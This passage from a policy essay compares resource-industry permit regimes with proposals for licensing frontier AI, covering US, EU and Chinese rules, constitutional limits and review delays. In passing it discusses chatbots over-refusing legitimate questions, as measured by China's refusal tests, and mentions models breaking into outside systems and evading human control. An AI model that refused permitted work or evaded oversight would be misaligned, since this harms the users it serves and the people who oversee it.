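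The government's power is also weaker than it would be under a permit scheme. Commerce restricted only foreigners' access, but Anthropic couldn't tell which users were foreign, so the order led to a total shutdown. A developer with reliable nationality checks might have kept serving Americans. An American could also use a model to attack a power grid, and export law does little to prevent that.

### Disclosure laws in California, New York and Illinois

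California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. They must also publish a report on each new frontier model by the time it is released. They have 15 days to tell the state about a critical safety incident, or 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The state can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a violation.

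A developer can comply with all of these requirements and still release a dangerous model. It doesn't have to wait for the state to reply, and no official has to find its safeguards adequate. The duty to follow its own framework constrains it somewhat, but also gives a cautious developer a reason to promise less in that framework.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, defends this approach as a way to gather evidence. Governments may entrench bad rules if they act early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. California therefore lets companies design their own precautions, makes them disclose the evidence, and tries to check their claims. Singer and colleagues think the state still needs better evaluators and fuller incident reports, and they don't want SB 53 to be its final policy.

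This argument is persuasive for the first few years of a technology whose dangers are unclear. It is weaker after 2026, when models broke into outside systems, because more evidence is useful only if somebody has the power to act on it.

New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. New York's, which takes effect in January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. The legislature first passed a version that would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final version dropped this ban. Even under the ban, developers would have judged the risk themselves, at least at first, so they wouldn't have needed prior approval. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, concludes that no law on the books requires a developer's safety practices to be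 adequate. The bills before Congress haven't changed this.

### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act is closer to supervision than to licensing. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks after a model's training passes 10^25 operations, or after learning that it will. The Commission may therefore hear about a model before its training is finished, but it can't stop the run merely by not replying.

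The developer then has to test the model, assess and reduce serious risks, protect the model against theft, and report serious incidents. These duties apply whether or not the Commission asks about them. A voluntary code of practice describes them in more detail and includes a safety report, which the developer normally sends to the Commission's AI Office by the time the model goes on the market. The AI Office doesn't have to approve the report.

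Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, or €15 million if that is higher. It can also demand information, evaluate a model itself, and require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall one. It doesn't appear to have ordered a withdrawal so far. The arrangement resembles a food regulator that can clear a product from the shelves but doesn't inspect it first. (The Act does require outside assessment of some AI systems before sale, such as certain biometric ones, but that depends on how customers will use the system and not on how capable the underlying model is.)

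Italy's data protection authority has blocked a leading AI product under a different law. On 30 March 2023 it ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' personal data, and OpenAI made ChatGPT unavailable in Italy. The authority published its reasons and, within two weeks, a list of what the company had to fix. ChatGPT returned on 28 April after OpenAI added privacy notices, an age check, and a way to object to the use of personal data for training.

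Italy's block lasted longer than the American suspension of Fable. Both came after release and ended with changes to the product, but in Italy's case anyone could read the authority's objections and compare them with OpenAI's changes. Secrecy may sometimes be justified when the evidence would show people how to attack computers, but that is hardly a reason to hide who decides and by what procedure.

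### Registration in China

China's rules on generative AI, which took effect on 15 August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. A company whose service could influence public opinion or mobilise people has to pass a security assessment and register. In practice, this covers most public chatbots. The rules don't apply to a company that only trains a model or uses it internally, so registration controls only public deployment.

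The company tests its own service and files the results with the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator. It also submits its user agreement, its rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and a bank of test questions. Provincial officials examine the application and may test the service themselves before sending the application to the national regulator.

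A technical standard published in February 2024 set the main pass marks:

- The company draws at least 1,000 questions from a bank of 2,000 or more, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable.
- From a separate bank of questions that the model should refuse, the company draws at least 300. The model must refuse at least 95% of them.
- From a bank of questions that it should answer, including ones about Chinese politics and history, the company again draws at least 300. The model may refuse no more than 5%.

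The last test stops a company from passing with a chatbot that refuses to discuss anything sensitive. Other regulators could copy it, because a model that refuses every question about chemistry would also look very safe. A national standard with similar tests replaced this one in 2025.

These tests mostly concern what a model writes. The standard lists 31 risks, starting with content that violates "core socialist values", followed by discrimination, commercial violations and breaches of personal rights. It doesn't cover whether a model can break into a network or evade human control. China has the clearest legal approval requirement of any major AI power, but it is designed mainly to control speech and would probably miss many of the dangers that worry people about frontier models.

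The regulator had registered 302 services by the end of 2024 and 346 by the end of March 2025, and has added many more since. It lists the services that pass but not those that fail or are withdrawn, so outsiders can't calculate a refusal rate. Companies can also revise an application before anyone records a refusal, much as BP did with its drilling plans in Australia.

Delays are easier to see. Baidu introduced its chatbot, Ernie Bot, to a limited group in March 2023 and couldn't open it to everyone until 31 August, although the rules weren't in force for most of that time. Apple's AI features reached American iPhones in October 2024 but still weren't available on Chinese ones at the end of 2025. Apple needed a Chinese partner as well as approval, and trade tensions may have contributed, so registration can't explain the whole delay.

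The James Madison Institute, an American free-market group, describes how registration in China turned into licensing and gave the state a veto over which AI products people can use. It warns that pre-release reviews in Washington could expand similarly, with officials first demanding safety measures and later demanding changes to models' outputs. The risk is real, particularly when the criteria are secret. Publishing the criteria and limiting them to specific physical and security dangers would make such expansion easier to notice and to challenge in court.

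### The gates in each jurisdiction

| Jurisdiction | Training gate | Scaling gate | Deployment gate | What it has blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States (federal) | No | No | In practice, for the most capable closed models, though officially voluntary | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 18 days, and the general release of GPT-5.6 for 13 |
| California | No | No | No, but developers must publish a report by release | Nothing, since it has no power to refuse |
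| New York and Illinois | No | No | No, disclosure and incident reports only | Nothing |
| European Union | No, but developers must notify the Commission at 10^25 operations | No, but they must keep assessing risks | No, but the Commission can restrict or withdraw a model later | No known withdrawal under the AI Act. Italy blocked ChatGPT for four weeks under privacy law |
| China | No | No | Yes, registration for most public services | Unknown, because the regulator doesn't publish refusals |

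## What carries over from oil and mining to AI, and what does not?

Most resource-law procedures could be copied for AI, but they would have less force. The state usually owns the oil, and the oil can't move, so a government that refuses a drilling permit keeps the field and can refuse again later. Refusing a permit for an AI model restricts a private business. The government may have to defend that decision in court, and someone else may build much the same model within months.

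### Features that could be copied

The rule that one approval gives no right to the next is the easiest to copy, since it needs only clear drafting and officials who stick to it. American constitutional law supports it. In *Board of Regents v. Roth* (1972), a state university declined to renew a lecturer's one-year contract without giving a reason. The Supreme Court held that the university owed him neither reasons nor a hearing, because the contract gave him no claim to a second year. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, apply the case to AI. They want the law to specify when any entitlement begins, because a developer that has spent heavily on design may think it has a right to train. They also recommend permits that lapse unless the developer renews them.

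Expiry dates would serve a different purpose in AI. Norway's drill-or-drop deadlines push companies to keep going, whereas an AI permit would expire so that the authority could reassess the model. But if hospitals and thousands of software companies rely on a model, the authority will be very reluctant to let the permit lapse. The developer should therefore have to apply for renewal months before the permit expires and keep an older, approved version ready. Expiry would not stop people from using published weights.

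Norway's ministry judges an oil company's competence, finances and past conduct before awarding it a licence. An AI authority could judge a developer's security, its incident record and the accuracy of its earlier forecasts. A new developer has no record, so the authority might start it on a smaller training run. Carpenter and Ezell note that regulation also has a side benefit, since regulated companies often have to set up compliance departments, whose reports make the whole company easier to observe.

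Conditions attached to one stage of a permit are useful only if somebody checks at the next stage that they were met. Drug regulators often approve a medicine on condition that the company studies it further. Carpenter and Ezell cite research on drugs that the Food and Drug Administration approved in 2008, which found that five years later the companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments. An AI authority could refuse to renew a permit until the developer had met its conditions, so a developer who ignored them would lose the permit automatically.

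Financial security is harder to copy. Engineers can estimate what it costs to fill a pit, so a mining company can set aside money for cleanup. The cost of an accident is less predictable. In 2010 American law required offshore oil companies to show they could pay at least $35 million for a spill, or up to $150 million at riskier sites. That year's Macondo spill cost BP about $65 billion. An AI catastrophe could cost more than any developer could pay, so a bond would be better suited to covering closure than accidents. If a developer goes bankrupt, somebody has to keep guarding its weights or destroy every copy, and the authority could require money for this before training begins.

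Separating AI safety regulation from industry promotion would require some reorganisation. The main American testing centre for AI belongs to the Commerce Department, which also promotes American exports, and Britain set up its AI institute inside the department responsible for technology policy. The record of the Minerals Management Service shows how combining the two roles can weaken safety regulation. A separate authority would also need to pay enough to hire people who can challenge the developers' engineers.

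### Owning the oil and regulating a business

Norway's government can keep companies out of an area by not offering it, without having to show that drilling would be dangerous. Ownership also allowed the state oil company to take a default 50% share of every new licence from 1973 (Thomassen 2025, *The Iraqi Connection*). Hasan Zakariya, an Iraqi lawyer who had worked for OPEC, recommended this kind of partnership to Norway partly because it let a state watch the oil companies from within.

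Governments don't own the models that private companies train. To require permits, they would have to forbid an activity by law and then grant exceptions, and developers could challenge both the law and each refusal. Permits don't depend on public ownership, though. American states require them for oil drilling even though private landowners hold much of the oil under the mainland. A government can also regain some of an owner's freedom to set terms by attaching conditions to things it does control, such as land for data centres, public computers and its own contracts.

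A refusal might still cost the American government money. The Fifth Amendment requires it to pay for private property taken for public use, and some regulations count as takings. Mark and Scher leave open whether this would protect a developer that has invested in a model it can't release. Coal mining offers two precedents. In 1922 the Supreme Court ruled against a Pennsylvania law that stopped companies from mining coal where this would make the ground under people's houses sink, saying that a regulation that "goes too far" is a taking. In 1987 it upheld a similar law by five votes to four. That law protected the public from harm and made the companies leave less than 2% of their coal in the ground.

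A developer that can't publish its weights but can still sell access to the model looks more like the coal companies of 1987. A developer that could never use a finished model would have a stronger claim.

### Free speech

Releasing a model may raise a question of free speech that drilling a well does not. Mark and Scher expect American courts to protect the algorithms that engineers write and discuss, but not the model's weights, which are instructions to a machine. Their main precedent is a 1990s dispute over Snuffle, an encryption program whose author, Daniel Bernstein, needed a government licence to publish it. A trial court treated his source code as speech, but the rulings in the case don't bind other courts. Mark and Scher also expect courts to protect text that people write with a model's help.

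*AI and the First Amendment* (Barthold, 2026) argues that what a model writes is speech, not conduct, and that protecting it is clearly better than letting the government decide which outputs are allowed. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) finds it unclear whether weights are speech, but would build First Amendment protections into any licensing regime anyway. Vagle's approach is safer, because a scheme designed to pass the stricter test will survive however the courts rule.

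According to Mark and Scher, a scheme that licenses speech needs clear standards, prompt decisions and access to a court, and the government has to justify each refusal. Courts developed some of these safeguards in film censorship cases. The three-permit scheme for Larkfield, the imaginary developer, would mostly meet the requirements for standards, deadlines and court review. But it requires Larkfield to prove that its model is safe, while courts may require the authority to prove that it isn't. Congress could split the burden by requiring the developer to supply the evidence and the authority then to show which published requirement the model fails.

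The authority's power to refuse a model because of an unforeseen danger would be the hardest part to defend, since it leaves so much to officials' judgement. Congress could limit this power to listed kinds of catastrophe. The unpublished American framework has a worse problem, since outsiders don't know which models it covers, as Conner points out. Londono (2026), in *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, warns that the government's power to punish AI companies has few clear limits, which puts protected expression at risk.

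Courts would also look at what the tests measure. If the authority tests whether a model can break into networks, a judge may treat the requirement as a rule about conduct and ask only whether it is substantially related to an important public interest. If officials check the model's answers for instructions on making a pathogen, the judge may treat it as a restriction on particular content, which must be narrowly drawn and serve a compelling interest. Mark and Scher think a narrow rule on biological weapons could meet even that stricter standard. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a ban that covered teaching peaceful conflict resolution to terrorist groups, without requiring proof that the groups planned an imminent attack.

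A permit that depended on a model's opinions would probably fail. Frazier (2026) similarly argues in *Who Writes the AI Constitution?* that the documents in which companies set out their models' values are a powerful way to influence models, but that regulating their contents runs into the First Amendment.

Publishing a model's weights is the only kind of release that nobody can undo, so requiring a permit matters most there. But it is also the kind of release that most resembles publishing a book, which makes requiring a permit awkward.

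### Authority from Congress and fair hearings

Congress wrote the stages of offshore oil development into a statute, but it has given no agency similar power over AI models. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court required clear authorisation from Congress before an agency decides a question of great economic or political importance. In *Loper Bright* (2024), it told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes. Mark and Scher conclude that a permit scheme needs a new, explicit law. They doubt that a president could base such a scheme on the Defense Production Act, which is meant to secure supplies for national defence, not to restrict a product.

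Regulators would have to follow a stricter process to revoke a permit than to refuse one. In *Bell v. Burson* (1971), the Supreme Court held that Georgia had to give an uninsured driver a hearing before suspending his licence after an accident. A developer could expect a similar hearing before losing a deployment permit. Courts make exceptions for emergencies, and have let officials seize diseased food first and hear the owner afterwards. Mark and Scher think a model that posed an imminent danger would probably qualify for such an exception.

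### Regulating companies instead of models

Officials can draw an oil field on a map, but they would have trouble saying where one AI model ends and the next begins. Ball and Ramakrishnan list some of the difficulties in measuring training compute, such as whether to count the computation used to generate training data or a run that crashed and had to restart, and how to treat a model that keeps learning after release. If American states settled these questions differently, a model could be covered in one state and exempt in the next. If a rule were instead triggered by dangerous abilities, a developer could avoid it by not looking for them.

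They would instead cover any company that spent more than $1 billion on frontier research and development in the past year, or plans to this year. They compare AI with banking, where a failure inside a bank can make a safe financial product risky overnight, whereas a drug rarely becomes more dangerous after it leaves the factory. Some AI risks also arise from the company as a whole rather than from any one model. An employee might sabotage the company's safety systems, a foreign government might steal an important algorithm, or two models might be harmless separately and dangerous together. A covered company might have to report regularly on its models' abilities, and also report any major decision likely to bring a large gain in capability, whatever it calls the result.

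A company could try to stay under the $1 billion threshold by dividing its spending among subsidiaries. Courts already know how to look through such arrangements, and there are so few frontier developers that the attempt would be obvious. A more serious objection is that dangerous abilities may spread to companies that spend far less than $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer to this.

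Oil law regulates both companies and projects. AI law would probably need to do the same, because an authority that could only punish a company by closing it entirely would hardly ever do so.

Bank regulators have a milder sanction that resembles a scaling gate. In 2018, after a scandal over fake accounts, the Federal Reserve barred Wells Fargo from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017 until it improved its management. The limit lasted until 2025. A similar order could stop an AI developer from training models stronger than its existing ones until it had fixed its security. The authority would have to define "stronger", which is harder than measuring a bank's assets.

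### Refused oil and refused models

If nobody builds the Pebble mine, the salmon streams there survive, whatever happens at other mines. Refusing a permit for an oil field to protect the climate achieves less, because other countries may pump more to meet the demand. Refusing a permit for an AI model is more like refusing the oil permit, because a model that could help someone make a pathogen is about as dangerous if a developer builds it in another country.

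Companies could put pressure on governments even though the oil couldn't move. Thomassen recounts that when Iraq's government tried to raise charges at the port of Basra in the late 1950s, the foreign companies that controlled its oil produced less there. They could play one country off against another until the producing states agreed on common principles in 1968. More recently, The Metals Company sought permission for the same kind of seabed mining from a second regulator. An AI developer that can rent chips abroad can go elsewhere more easily than the oil companies or The Metals Company could, so governments that want their refusals to last have a strong reason to agree on common rules.

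The finished model also has to be guarded. A drug that fails its trials mostly sits on a shelf, as Carpenter and Ezell observe, but people have much more reason to steal or imitate a model. The weights of a model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, take up a terabyte. They would fit on a pocket-sized drive, and a thief with a one-gigabit-per-second connection could copy them in a little over two hours. A regulator that refuses to allow deployment should therefore also order the developer to delete the model or store it securely.

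Competitors may catch up without stealing anything. Huxiu's *美国政府对前沿AI模型实施事实上的许可制度，GPT-5.6与Anthropic模型受限发布* (2026), a Chinese analysis of the American restrictions in June, warns that advanced abilities could appear in smaller, cheaper open models a few months later. In that case, refusing a model only delays the spread of its abilities. A six-month delay could be very useful if people fix vulnerable software in that time, but it could achieve little without a plan.

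### Can a developer hide a training run?

The best reply to worries about evasion is that training needs a lot of equipment. If each of Larkfield's 200,000 chips draws 1.5 kilowatts, including cooling, the data centre needs 300 megawatts, which is hard to hide from the electricity company. Neighbours notice data centres too, and Resources cites an estimate that local opposition has halted or delayed about $156 billion of planned data centre investment in the United States. Carpenter and Ezell add that cloud companies may be able to detect a large training run that the developer hasn't reported.

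Unlike a drilling site, though, a training run can be divided. Christoph, who wants to regulate computation, concedes that developers might split up their work to stay below a threshold. This is harder when the threshold is low. ControlAI's data centre licence would apply at 100 chips, so Larkfield would need 2,000 separate sites to avoid it. If the threshold were 10,000 chips, 20 sites would be enough. Spreading the work would also slow it down, because the chips have to exchange data constantly.

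Inspectors would find it much harder to detect what happens after the large training run, because post-training and running a stolen copy can both use far fewer chips. Better algorithms will also reduce the equipment needed to reach a given level of ability. The physical evidence is therefore useful for enforcing a training permit, less useful for a scaling permit, and of little help once someone has published or stolen the weights.

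The small number of frontier developers should make supervision easier. Ball and Ramakrishnan count five to ten in the United States. An authority with 500 technical staff could assign at least 50 to each, whereas one engineer in New Orleans reviewed several hundred drilling permits a year before Macondo. This advantage will disappear if training becomes cheap enough for hundreds of companies.

### How much can change during a review?

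The Jackdaw gas field changed little during the 21 months its second approval took, but frontier AI changes faster. Kinniment and colleagues estimate that the length of the tasks AI models can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would take, is doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would grow about tenfold during a 12-month review. The best public models now manage tasks of up to 27 hours. If the trend continued, a model that waited a year for approval would be released alongside models that could manage tasks of about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks.

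The last column below uses a doubling time of seven months, which the same group estimated in early 2025.

| Length of review | Growth in task length, doubling every 3.6 months | Growth in task length, doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 15 days | 1.1 times | 1.05 times |
| 45 days | 1.3 times | 1.2 times |
| 90 days | 1.8 times | 1.3 times |
| 12 months | 10 times | 3.3 times |
| 21 months | 57 times | 8 times |

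A model that can complete tasks ten times longer isn't ten times better at everything. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models remain weaker at work requiring judgement. For example, when models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff found none of them useful.

The calculation also assumes that everyone else keeps going. If all the leading developers faced the same reviews, overall progress would slow, especially if the reviews kept new models out of AI research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises METR's estimate that capabilities are advancing roughly twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI is doing research. Slowing this down is a benefit of the reviews for people worried about catastrophe, but the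 main drawback for a country whose competitors don't slow down.

A delay also costs the developer money. Huxiu points out that a frontier model earns much of its return soon after release, while few competitors can match it. Oil in a delayed field can still be sold later, though perhaps at a different price.

Short reviews that overlap with other work would avoid most of this. If the authority needs 45 days to review a deployment but can do 30 of them during training and the developer's own tests, the developer waits only 15 days. Task length at the frontier then grows by about 10% during the wait instead of 33%. METR's assessment of Anthropic shows that outsiders can examine a company while it keeps working and, despite redactions, share their main conclusions about risk. However, reviewers who work inside a company can more easily become too friendly with the people they are reviewing.

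Frequent reviews can still cause long delays in total. If a developer had to apply for a scaling permit every time task length doubled, it would apply about 3.3 times a year. If each review took 15 days, the developer would spend about 50 days a year waiting, unless it applied early or did other work in the meantime.

Writing the rules may take longer than applying them, so an authority could decide every application within 45 days and still be using badly outdated tests. Mark and Scher describe the normal American process for an important regulation, in which the White House can take up to 90 days to review a draft, the public then usually gets 30 to 60 days to comment, and a final review can take another 90 days. These steps can take up to 240 days, not counting the time officials need to draft the rule and answer comments, and task length would grow more than fourfold in that time. New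 reporting forms need a separate approval, which can take up to 208 days, plus a final review of up to 60 days.

Mark and Scher want Congress to exempt an AI regulator from much of this process. That would save time, but public comment lets outsiders catch mistakes. Congress could instead specify the kinds of danger in the statute and require public comment on the broad criteria, while letting the regulator quickly replace individual tests as newer models make them obsolete.

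### Would permits protect the largest companies?

Permits have fixed costs, which burden newcomers most. If the tests and paperwork for one model cost $20 million, they take 1% of a $2 billion training budget but 20% of a $100 million one. A sensible safety rule in resource law can have the same effect. In 2024 the US Interior Department tightened its requirements for offshore clean-up guarantees and expected to demand about $6.9 billion in new ones. It exempted companies with investment-grade credit ratings. The exemption made sense because weaker companies are more likely to go bankrupt and leave the public to pay for the clean-up, but it also favored the largest companies.

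Norway admitted smaller companies without lowering its safety standards. Because licences usually go to groups, a small company can take a share while the operator does the drilling. From 2005 the state also refunded 78% of exploration costs to companies that had no profits to deduct them from. Many smaller exploration companies entered in the following years. An AI authority could similarly pay for a newcomer's first evaluation, or let it train in a secure public data centre, since few newcomers would want to train in a competitor's.

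An AI permit would at least lack the exclusive rights of an oil licence, so Larkfield's permit wouldn't stop anyone else from training a similar model. A high spending threshold, like the one Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest, would also exempt most startups. But regulators may become too comfortable with a small industry. Carpenter and Ezell suspect that approval regulation works best with only a few large companies, and an authority that finds a few developers easier to supervise has little reason to welcome more.

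Customers could lose out too. Huxiu warns that strict limits might leave the strongest models with a few government-approved organisations, which would weaken everyone else's ability to defend themselves. A staged release should therefore have a date by which access widens unless the authority finds a specific problem.

### Dependence on revenue

A government that earns a lot from an industry has a reason to approve its projects. Resources attributes much of the local support for coal, oil and gas in the United States to well-paid jobs, royalties for landowners and tax revenue for schools. Norway taxes oil profits at 78%, so if the state also owns 20% of a field, it receives about 82% of the profit (20% directly, plus 78% of the other 80%). Refusing a profitable field therefore costs the state much more than it costs the companies.

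The Groningen gas field shows how this can affect safety. The field earned the Dutch state roughly €360 billion over its life. In January 2013, a few months after the magnitude 3.6 earthquake, the mining regulator advised the government to cut production as quickly as possible. Production instead rose to about 54 billion cubic metres that year, and the cuts came later. A parliamentary inquiry concluded in 2023 that the authorities and companies had persistently neglected local residents' interests.

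Norway depends on oil too, but has kept the waters off Lofoten closed to drilling. It helps that the state puts its oil revenue into a fund and aims to spend only about 3% of the fund's value each year, so the annual budget doesn't depend on approving the next field.

Resources suggests taxing AI, perhaps with a "token tax" on its use, and putting some of the money into a permanent fund. Anthropic and OpenAI have both called for such a fund. The fund would spread the benefits of AI more widely, but a tax on use would bring the government more money each time the authority approved a popular model. The temptation to approve models for the revenue would be weaker if the government saved most of it, as Norway does, than if it spent it on schools.

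Governments can come to depend on tax revenue from AI without a special AI tax. California relies heavily on income tax from people who make money on technology shares. If the state refused to let a large developer release its best model and the developer's share price collapsed, the state's income tax revenue would soon fall.
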